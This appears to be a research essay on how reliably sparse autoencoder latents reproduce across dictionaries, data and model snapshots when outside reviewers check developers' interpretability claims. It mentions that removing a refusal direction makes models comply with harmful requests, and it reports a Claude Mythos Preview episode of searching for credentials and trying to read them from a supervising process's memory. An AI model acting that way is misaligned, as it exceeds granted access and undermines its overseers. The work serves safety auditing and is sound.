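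In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" latent. It fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", even though the probe detected the S there and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other latent. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it.

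Training for sparsity favors a "short" latent that also includes the "starts with S" direction. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions needs only √2 (about 1.41) and reconstructs the activations just as well. Because "short" always starts with S, the general "starts with S" latent can stay off for that word without making the reconstruction worse.

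Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features, one of which occurred only when a second, more general one was present. The latent for the general feature did not fire when the specific feature appeared, but its decoder vector still pointed exactly in the general feature's direction. A reviewer who compared only decoder vectors would therefore see a perfect match between this latent and one that fired whenever the general feature was present.

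"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably undercounts, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent still fires weakly. A "deception" latent could likewise fail to fire on a common form of deception that has its own latent, and the gaps would probably be in different places in a dictionary of another width.

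### How similar a general latent is to its parts

Suppose the developer's dictionary has a general "parent" latent, and the reviewer's wider dictionary has n "children" in its place. If the children's decoder vectors are perpendicular and the parent is their equal sum, scaled to length one, then

parent = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / √n

and the parent's cosine with each child is 1/√n. With two children it is 0.71, which just passes a threshold of 0.7. With three it is 0.58, and every child fails. Yet nothing has been lost, because adding the three children in equal amounts gives exactly the parent's direction.

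The result changes if one child has a larger weight in the parent than the others. With weights of 0.8, 0.42 and 0.42, the parent matches the first child at 0.8 but doesn't match the other two. The reviewer would then report a match, even though the matching latent covers only part of the developer's feature.

Children of the same parent usually have something in common, which makes them more similar to the parent. If every pair of children has a cosine of ρ, the parent's cosine with each child is

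√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

| Number of children | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

As the number of children grows, the value approaches √ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the parent therefore matches every child at the 0.7 threshold, no matter how many there are. At ρ = 0.25, the value falls below 0.7 when there are four or more children.

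For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 768 latents has one for days of the week in general, while a dictionary with 49,152 has latents for individual days. The general latent's direction is close to the average of the individual ones, as assumed in the calculation. Whether it would match any of them at 0.7 depends on how similar the individual directions are to one another. A reviewer can measure that similarity in their own dictionary, then check whether the developer's vector has roughly the cosine with those directions given by the formula.

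The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects whether training keeps the children separate. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analysed an objective that charges λ for each active latent. Suppose k children are active at once, and each adds a component of size α to what they all share. Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. A single shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα², so it is cheaper when

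λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three active children and α = 0.5, the predicted switch is at λ = 0.375. On artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear. A reviewer whose dictionary is sparser than the developer's might therefore find only a general latent, even at the same width. If only one child is ever active at a time, the shared latent does not reduce the sparsity penalty, and the children would merge only if the dictionary had too few latents.

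### Which latents in a wider dictionary are new?

A wider dictionary could contain finer versions of a narrower dictionary's features, features that the narrower one lacks, or both. Leask and colleagues separated these cases with a method they call stitching, in which they added a latent from a wider dictionary to a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the narrower dictionary lacked. If it rose, the narrower dictionary already contained that information, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

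"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. It measures how reconstruction error changes when latents from a wider dictionary are added to a narrower one. Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so the paper predicts each latent's effect from its highest decoder cosine similarity with the narrower dictionary's latents. Adding latents below a similarity threshold usually reduced the error, and adding those above it usually increased it.

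One study compared a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536 and classed 657 of the wider dictionary's latents, or 43%, as new. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the narrower dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The wider dictionary's error was 0.29 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher. The narrower dictionary was therefore missing information about the phrase, not just representing it under another label.

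For the other latents, Leask and colleagues swapped related groups between the two dictionaries. A group could contain one latent from the narrow dictionary and several from the wide one, as in ordinary splitting. But some latents in the wide dictionary were similar to several in the narrow one, which suggests that the wide dictionary had combined features as well as split them.

For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A wider dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". A parent latent that splits into two perpendicular children can have the same cosine with each child, so a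 reviewer can't tell from the cosine alone which kind of relationship they have found.

Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, based on how adding latents affected the error. A reviewer who used 0.7 when comparing the two Gemma dictionaries could count many finer versions of existing latents as new.

### Breaking a latent into parts

To find out what the wider dictionaries had combined, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. It learned to rebuild each vector from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". For a latent that responds to Albert Einstein, the meta-latents included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

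Descriptions of these parts helped identify the original latents. GPT-4o-mini used them to pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary narrow dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

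However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. That is still far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would have cosines of about 0.11 or 0.12 with a given vector and together explain about 5% of it. (A dictionary fitted to random vectors would do somewhat better.) But with 45% of the variance unexplained, the "Einstein" latent could easily contain something specific to Einstein that the listed parts leave out. The experiment shows that many latents in wide dictionaries have recognisable parts, but not that they consist only of those parts.

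A developer's latent could be a compound of several concepts. For example, a "strategic manipulation" latent might combine planning, other people's beliefs and concealment, while the reviewer's narrower dictionary might represent the same activations with three separate latents. The reviewer would then find evidence for each component but no latent for manipulation.

### Should the reviewer's dictionary be narrower or wider?

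If the reviewer's dictionary is narrower than the developer's, it may lack the feature, as the 768-latent dictionary lacked "make sure". Or it may contain only a broader parent latent, which fires on the developer's examples and on many other inputs. For example, a latent for computer code would be active throughout an episode that a developer described as "unsafe and risky code", but its activity would provide almost no support for the word "unsafe".

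A developer's latent is more likely to reappear if the reviewer's dictionary is wider. In dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, trained on a public collection of web pages, 89% of the latents in a 3,072-latent dictionary had a match in a 12,288-latent dictionary, slightly more than the 83% that had a match in another dictionary of the same width trained with a different seed. Only 26% of the wider dictionary's latents had a match in the narrower one. A low figure was inevitable in that direction, because 3,072 latents can match at most 25% of 12,288 latents one-to-one.

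But a wider dictionary also increases absorption, and it may split a broad feature into many parts. A reviewer with the resources would do better to train dictionaries of several widths than to train only the largest one they can. Leask and colleagues also recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. In their GPT-2 experiments, reconstruction error was still falling at the largest width, so no size stood out as complete.

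A reviewer who has labelled examples of the feature can detect splitting with a method from Chanin and colleagues. The reviewer trains a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent clearly improves the classifier, this suggests that the feature is split across those latents. In one Gemma dictionary, separate latents responded to lower-case and upper-case L, and using both identified words starting with L much better than using either alone. With this method, the reviewer could find which latents to check for a group match without testing every combination.

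### The text used for training

A dictionary is trained on the activations a model produces on some collection of text. The developer may use private transcripts from post-training, in which the model writes code and operates tools, while an outside reviewer may have only public web pages and books. The two dictionaries are then trained on different samples of the same model's activations.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much the training data matters for a safety-related feature. They trained two ReLU dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. They trained each on 400 million tokens, using the Pile, a public collection of web pages and other documents, for one and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, for the other.

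They then looked for the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Earlier research had shown that removing this direction makes models comply with harmful requests, so a good dictionary should represent it. One latent from the chat dictionary came closer to the refusal direction than a weighted sum of 32 latents from the Pile dictionary. It fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The Pile dictionary's most similar latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb". Removing the chat latent's direction from the model stopped refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's.

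The Pile dictionary had no clean latent for refusal, but the usual quality measures only weakly reflected this. On chat text, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary. On Pile text, it explained 81% and the chat dictionary 74%. A reviewer could easily accept the loss of six percentage points on chat text without realising that the refusal latent was a problem.

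The training data even mattered more than the model version. A dictionary trained on chat text using the base model (the version before chat training) represented the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat model itself. This is encouraging for a reviewer who has suitable transcripts but not the exact snapshot. But Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and trained only one dictionary in each condition. The seed could explain part of the difference, though probably not all of a gap of more than 32 latents to one.

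The same GPT-2 dictionaries used to compare widths also show how changing the training data compares with other changes. The table gives the share of latents that had a match in the other dictionary, based on the nearest decoder vector.

| What differed between the two dictionaries | Share with a match |
| --- | --- |
| Seed | 55% |
| Number of active latents (16, 32 or 64) | 43% to 56% |
| Type of autoencoder (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54% to 60% |
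| Training text | 6% to 29% |

The lowest figures for training text come from comparisons with TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. But even two pairs of ordinary web collections gave only 24% and 29%, although those runs used the same seed, which should have made matching easier. The results come from one layer of one small model, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere. They still suggest that the seed-only rates in earlier sections are much too high for a reviewer who has to use different text.

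### Letting the model write the training text

A reviewer without the developer's data could train a dictionary on text generated by the model itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaithfulSAE*, giving each model only the marker that begins a text and letting it continue freely. They suspected that dictionaries are less reproducible when trained on text unfamiliar to the model, so they compared TopK dictionaries from two seeds for each collection of text. The table shows the share of latents with a one-to-one decoder match of at least 0.7. FLAN contains instructions and answers, and FineWeb contains web pages.

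| Model | Model's own text | FLAN | The Pile | FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | 71% | 61% | – | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29% | 13% | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 53% | – | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | – | 58% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39% | – | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | – | 11% | 9% |

The Pythia results fit the hypothesis, since those models had no instruction training and FLAN would have been unusual for them. But two other instruction collections gave almost the same rate as the model's own text in Pythia 1.4B, and the model's own text had no consistent advantage over web text. Cho and colleagues suggest that their generated collections weren't varied enough, because their first tokens covered only a small part of each model's vocabulary.

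The low rates for the larger models may partly reflect short training. Most dictionaries saw 100 million tokens, compared with a billion or more in several experiments described earlier. Within each collection, the compared dictionaries differed only in their seed, so the results don't measure the overlap between a developer's dictionary trained on one collection and a reviewer's trained on another.

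Cho and colleagues didn't test instruction-tuned models, which are the ones a safety reviewer would usually examine. A model generating text freely from an empty prompt would also rarely search a file system or try to get around a restriction, so the reviewer would need to give it tasks and tools to produce activations like those in a developer's post-training transcripts.

### Why a rare behaviour may have no latent

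The rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be to have a good chance of containing a latent for it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the training data. A dictionary had about an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fired). By this rough rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

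Suppose a model tries to use credentials it wasn't given about once in every 50,000 tokens of agentic transcripts, which record it using tools to complete tasks. A developer who trained a dictionary only on those transcripts would need about 50,000 live latents for an even chance that one is dedicated to this behaviour. If a reviewer's text were 99% web pages and 1% similar transcripts, the behaviour would occur about once in 5 million tokens, and the reviewer would need about 5 million live latents for the same chance. If the text included no transcripts, the reviewer's training data would contain no examples of the behaviour.

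The rule is based on concepts that one word can name, and it may not hold for a broad property like deception. Web text contains much fraud, spying and lying, so a dictionary trained on it could learn a general latent that later fires on an agent's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in dictionaries trained on a mixture similar to the model's original training data. Some of their latents also responded to images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text, so a latent can apply well beyond the data that produced it.

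A latent that works on one kind of text doesn't reliably work on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined whether Gemma 2 dictionaries contain latents that show when the model recognises a question as answerable. Latents that worked on one set of questions worked inconsistently on others. Similarly, a "deception" latent from a reviewer's dictionary trained on web text might detect lies in fiction but miss a misleading report about a failed software test. If the developer's dictionary was trained on such reports, its latent could catch the misleading report but miss the fictional lies.

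The practical remedy is to train the dictionary on more text of the relevant kind. Kissane and colleagues mention earlier work in which Bricken and colleagues added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mixture and obtained more latents on that subject. For a claim about agentic behaviour, the reviewer could generate transcripts in which the model has opportunities to misbehave, along with ordinary ones. But if the collection is very narrow, a wide dictionary might use its spare latents to split familiar situations into very specific combinations.

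### A different layer

A developer might report only that it used a middle layer, so the reviewer has to guess which one. A small error may not matter much, because the residual stream keeps much of its content between neighbouring layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared latents in neighbouring layers and found that many features pass through from one layer to the next. Others were roughly logical combinations of earlier features, such as one feature AND another, and some became more specialised in later layers.

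If the reviewer's layer is much too early, the dictionary may have latents for the parts of the developer's feature but not for their combination. If it is too late, the model may have moved the information to a different token. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating latents on the word itself had little effect on the model's answer about its first letter, because attention had already copied the information to the final token of the prompt. A reviewer comparing activations token by token could then see no agreement, even though both layers carried the feature.

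### A different snapshot

A reviewer may also have to work with a different snapshot from the developer's, such as the released version instead of one from the middle of post-training. A dictionary often still works after the model is trained further. Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024), using Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. When they applied the base model's dictionary to Mistral's chat version, it explained 61% of the variance, compared with 69% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. The chat model's next-token loss was 1.80 with the base dictionary's reconstructions and 1.78 with the chat dictionary's, compared with 1.70 with the original activations.

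These results exclude tokens with unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of tokens and on which the transferred dictionaries failed badly. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions had unusually different weights.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at three depths each. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on the base models, using ordinary text. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base to the chat version raised it by another 2 or 3. Like the refusal experiments, this suggests that a mismatch in data can matter more than a mismatch in snapshots.

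Other kinds of fine-tuning have given mixed results. *SAE-FD* (2026) kept one dictionary fixed while training the language model Vicuna-7B on eight tasks in succession. At the end, the dictionary still explained 90% of the variance, and fine-tuning had lowered that figure by only 4.4 percentage points. The training method adds a small set of adjustable weights, so more extensive training might cause larger losses. For CLIP, a model that links images and text, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a dictionary from before standard fine-tuning "effectively collapses" afterwards. A penalty for moving away from the original activations kept the dictionary's reconstruction error low, but feature overlap between the two versions was still only 0.67.

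A dictionary can reconstruct the activations of two versions of a model well even when different latents fire. Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens for which the base and chat versions had clearly different activations, with a cosine below 0.9. On these tokens, the overlap between the two sets of active latents was only 0.1 to 0.5, although the dictionary could still reconstruct both versions' activations. They call this feature drift. Further training had mostly changed when existing features were active, without requiring many new directions.

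*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of latents. If a developer's feature belongs to such a subset, a dictionary's good average performance on the new snapshot is weak evidence about that feature.

Refusal in Gemma 2 2B is an example of how drift affects a particular claim. Galichin and colleagues picked the base dictionary's latents that fired most selectively on harmful requests in the chat model. The best one had a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, while a weighted sum of 64 reached 0.51. Removing that sum from the activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true refusal direction. The dictionary therefore contained directions that could control refusal, but they were spread over dozens of latents. Only 5 of the 64 were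 also among the 64 most selective latents in the base model.

A reviewer with the wrong snapshot of the model might find a latent whose decoder closely matches the developer's but which fires in different places. The simplest way to separate this from a difference between dictionaries is to run one fixed dictionary on both snapshots. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out, any change in the latents' values must then come from the model. Another method is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary shared by two versions of a model, which gives each latent a direction in both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses crosscoders to track which concepts change or emerge in chat training.

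Updating an existing dictionary takes much less training than building a new one. In the Mistral experiments, Kissane and colleagues adapted the base model's dictionary to the chat version with 5 million tokens and got about the same quality as a new dictionary trained on 800 million. A reviewer could save a lot of training by adapting their own dictionary for an earlier snapshot of the model. But a dictionary adapted from the developer's would not be independent of it.

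### A separately trained model

Two snapshots of one model usually share most of their activation space because one developed from the other, but two models trained from different random starting weights do not. If a model's whole residual stream were rotated and the weights that read from and write to it were adjusted to match, its outputs would stay nearly the same, so nothing in training forces separate models to end up with the same rotation. The direction for "secret credential" in one model may therefore have no particular meaning in the other.

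In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) tested sparse dictionaries on nine versions of Pythia 70M that differed in their random seeds. When a dictionary trained on one version reconstructed another's activations, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then ran the models on the same text, found the rotation that best aligned their activations, and applied the dictionary again. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

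McCann also reports average decoder cosines above 0.9 between dictionaries for these models, but a random rotation in 512 dimensions should reduce even the best cosines to about 0.2. The reported cosines are therefore hard to reconcile with the finding that the rotations look random, and the reconstruction results are more reliable evidence.

Very different snapshots of one model might pose a similar problem. In one Pythia model, a dictionary failed to transfer between an early checkpoint and the final one. Its explained variance was −0.86, which a fitted rotation raised to 0.73. McCann regards this result as weak because it covers only one layer and one pair of checkpoints. Snapshots from late in post-training should be much more alike, and a reviewer can check this by measuring how well one dictionary reconstructs both.

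The aligning map can also be affine, which lets it stretch and shift the space as well as rotate it. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to transfer dictionaries between language models of different sizes. They found that small and large models represent much of the same information in similar ways. Fitting the map requires activations from both models on the same text. A reviewer who trained a dictionary on a smaller open model, without access to the activations of the developer's private model, could show only that a similar feature exists in the open model and couldn't check the developer's claim about the private one.

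## What does a match establish?

When a reviewer has the right model and finds a match under a rule chosen in advance, the match is good evidence that the direction is not an accident of one training run. It can also support a claim about when the feature was active. It gives little support to the feature's label and, by itself, none to a claim about behaviour.

### Does the direction come from the model?

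Chance can't explain a cosine above 0.7 in a large activation space, so something the developer's and reviewer's training runs shared almost certainly moved both decoder vectors towards the same direction. The obvious candidate is the model's activations, but the runs also shared a training method and probably similar text, so the agreement could in principle come from those rather than from anything the model had learned.

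Shared starting weights would be the simplest artefact of this kind. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) noticed that the training loss levels off early, while the decoder vectors are still close to where they started. They trained dictionaries in which every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector, and explained variance fell by only about 6%.

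Suppose two dictionaries start from the same weights, and in each a certain latent ends up with a cosine of 0.85 with its starting vector. If the two versions moved in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other would be 0.85² ≈ 0.72. They would count as a match even though training had done nothing to bring them together. The reviewer can rule this out by drawing new starting weights for the second dictionary.

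The sparsity rule is harder to rule out as an explanation for the matches. The share of stable latents in GPT-2 differed widely between types of autoencoder, so the method clearly affects how much two runs agree, but this doesn't show that it supplies the directions they agree on. In the GPT-2 comparisons described earlier, dictionaries of different types matched each other about as often as dictionaries that differed only in their seed. If each sparsity rule imposed its own directions, dictionaries of different types should have matched less often.

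All of these types are shallow networks trained to reconstruct activations, so they could share a bias that this comparison can't reveal. A stronger test uses the same method and text but removes what the model has learned.

### Dictionaries for random transformers

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, ran an early version of this test. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and trained a dictionary on the result. Many latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training had given the original model richer structure than the text alone would provide.

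Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, with a less reassuring result, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained TopK dictionaries on the activations, and scored machine-written explanations for a sample of 100 latents from each dictionary.

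The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the larger models. A convincing label is weak evidence that the model learned anything, because the same procedure also produces convincing labels for random models. The scores were close to chance in a control where every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector.

Text itself probably supplies much of the structure. Suppose the activations entering a layer are

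x = Dz

where z is a sparse list of properties of the text and the columns of D are their directions. If W is a random weight matrix, the layer's output is

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed, from the columns of D to those of WD. A dictionary could find these new directions even though W is random. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks preserved this kind of sparse structure and may even have increased it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for Pythia.

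This argument casts doubt on matches as well as labels. Two dictionaries trained on the same random network would both be exposed to the columns of WD and might both learn them. A "password" latent could then reappear under every seed only because the token "password" always enters the network as the same vector.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training TopK dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, using the same settings as for the trained model. In the trained model, a large share of latents remained stable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. In the random model, the stable share collapsed, leaving most latents unstable. Explanations could still score highly for the random model, so checking whether latents reappeared showed a difference that explanation scores would have missed.

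I don't know of better evidence that a match reflects what a model has learned, but the test covers only one small model, and it compares whole dictionaries. A stable latent in a trained model could still be one of the few that would have been stable without training. The control may also have been fairly easy to distinguish from a trained model. Heap and colleagues found that a network whose random weights kept the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained model more than a network at its original starting weights did. Gerasimov and colleagues used a randomly initialised network, so it isn't known whether stability would also distinguish a trained model from the network that resembles it more closely.

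A reviewer who can run a randomised copy of the developer's model could apply the harder control to the disputed feature. The directions in the copy would differ, so the reviewer would look for latents that fire on the same tokens as the developer's latent and check whether they reappear across seeds. If these latents do reappear, the match in the real model may show little more than a consistent vocabulary.

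The variety of tokens that activate a latent is a cheaper indication. Heap and colleagues measured it by entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token v. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of about 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it tended to stay low, because latents mostly responded to one token or a few. A "strategic manipulation" latent that fires on many different words in suitable contexts is therefore hard to explain as a leftover from the input.

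### A direction that recurred but was not a feature

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, contains a counterexample. Nanda trained a dictionary with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda could not interpret these latents, and removing them barely affected how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions.

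Almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder vector. For 97.5% of them, the cosine with the group's average was above 0.95. A single input activated 95% of the group. A second dictionary, trained with a new seed, contained a similar group, and the two average encoder vectors had a cosine of 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a property of the model rather than an artefact of the autoencoder. When he trained another dictionary whose latents had to be perpendicular to the direction, a new group of rare latents formed around a different one.

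Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later offered an explanation. The encoder in this design subtracts a fixed bias from the activations before computing scores. Some neurons in the model are only ever weakly active, so after the subtraction each gives the encoder a nearly constant value. A latent that never learns a useful decoder direction only increases the loss when it fires, so training pushes its score down.

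Giving those constant inputs weights of the opposite sign lowers a latent's score on every token. If 20 neurons each supply a constant 0.1 and the latent's weight on each is −0.5, its score falls by 1 on every token. Its weights on all other neurons shrink towards zero. The constants depend on the model and the text, not on the seed, so failed latents in every run end up with much the same encoder vector.

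Anthropic called this a possible explanation and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. A reader of Nanda's post had already proposed something similar, that training was pushing the latents to fire as rarely as possible. Several directions may achieve this, which would explain why a new one appeared when Nanda excluded the first.

The recurring direction depended on the model, but only because the training method responds predictably to weakly active neurons. It didn't represent any property of the input.

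The usual matching rules would have rejected these latents because their decoder vectors looked random. With 2,048 neurons, the highest cosine between one random vector and 16,384 others is only about 0.1. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1. These latents would fail that test too, since a random decoder vector would typically give a cosine of about 0.02.

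Comparing only encoder vectors or firing could still mislead a reviewer. Latents with the same encoder vector tend to fire on the same tokens, whether or not they belong to the same dictionary. Anthropic also found that almost all other latents put similar weight on the weakly active neurons, which could inflate the cosine similarity between the encoder vectors of otherwise unrelated latents.

A recurring latent can reflect something in the model even if it has no obvious meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that fire on a large share of tokens, which some researchers had dismissed as training noise, and found that they have functional roles in the model. Whether a latent has a good explanation and whether it reflects something in the model therefore need separate tests.

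### When the feature is active

A decoder match alone doesn't show when a feature was active. If the reviewer's latent also fires on the tokens the developer highlighted, this fairly strongly supports a claim about a particular episode, because two separately trained encoders have detected the same thing in the same place.

The match also lets the reviewer look beyond the episodes the developer selected. They could run the matched latent over a random sample of transcripts and count how often it fires in ordinary ones. If the "security bypass" latent is active in half of all routine debugging sessions, its activity during a suspicious session is much weaker evidence, however well the two latents match.

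### What the label needs

The reviewer's latent has no label at first, and whoever labels it will read much the same examples as the developer did. If the developer's "guilt and shame" latent actually tracks the vocabulary of apology, its match will too, and the new top examples will look just as much like guilt. When two people or models independently choose the same label, they show that the examples suggest it, but the label could still be wrong.

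A good explanation score adds little to the evidence from a match, as Korznikov and colleagues' results show. They froze the decoder vectors at random values in one set of dictionaries, froze the encoder vectors at random values in another, and let the vectors move only slightly in a third. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones.

To test a label, the reviewer needs passages on which rival labels make different predictions. Here is how this might work for "guilt and shame":

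| Passage | Guilt | Vocabulary of apology | Departing from an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A character lies awake after letting a friend down, and the text never mentions guilt or regret | fires | silent | silent |
| A routine email begins "Sorry for the late reply" | silent | fires | silent |
| An assistant cheerfully ignores a word limit that the user has said is optional | silent | silent | fires |

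The reviewer would write many passages of each kind before running the latent on any of them. They should also check weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues found that these fitted their interpretations less well, possibly because a learned direction differed slightly from the one they wanted.

The tokens that a latent promotes provide a further check on its label. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model the explanations it had written from the activations and asked it to predict which output tokens each latent would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for individual neurons and 50% for guessing. The dictionary is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. If a label derived from the inputs also predicts the outputs, that is evidence about the model, because the dictionary's training could not have built in the match.

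A label that passes these tests may still not support everything a developer wants to claim. A latent could respond specifically to guilt because the model is representing how a person would feel about emptying the files, which wouldn't establish that the model regards its own action as wrong.

### What a causal claim needs

Training the dictionary doesn't involve the model's later layers, so two runs can agree on a direction that the model hardly uses. Causal findings can also be stable when the latents aren't. *PhysSAE* reports that the locations of causal effects stayed consistent across separately trained physics networks, even though the dictionaries for each network differed from seed to seed.

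Anthropic's experiment with the "unsafe and risky code" feature shows that a feature can exist without there being a simple account of what it does. A user asked Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it. Anthropic resampled this episode while steering with the feature's decoder vector in both directions, at various strengths.

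Subtracting the vector reduced the model's search for credentials, as we would expect if the feature promotes risky behaviour. The model didn't consider reading the memory and carried on with the task by ordinary means. Adding the vector also reduced the search, but in this case the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of the feature made the unwanted action more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that this happens because the feature represents both the risky action and a negative connotation, so a moderate addition makes the action more likely while a stronger one triggers refusal.

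The negative connotation is plausible, but the refusals are better evidence for it than the feature's similarity to emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors were all for intense negative emotions, such as "hateful" and "disgusted", but even the top three had a cosine of only 0.13 with the feature. That is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but each of these vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

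A matching latent in a second dictionary would confirm that the direction is reproducible. The match would be equally compatible with "this feature makes the model take risks" and "this feature makes the model refuse", neither of which is a complete description. A reviewer who tested only subtracting the direction would probably conclude that it makes the model take risks, while one who tested only strongly adding it would probably conclude that it makes the model refuse.

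When the effect depends on strength in this way, an imperfect match can give the developer and the reviewer different results, even if they steer towards the same feature at the same nominal strength. If the reviewer's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.75 with the developer's, steering at a strength of 0.10 adds only 0.075 along the developer's direction. Suppose the model mostly refuses once that component reaches 0.08. The developer would then see fewer unwanted actions, while the reviewer might see more. The rest of the reviewer's steering vector, with a length of about 0.066, is perpendicular to the developer's direction and could have effects of its own.

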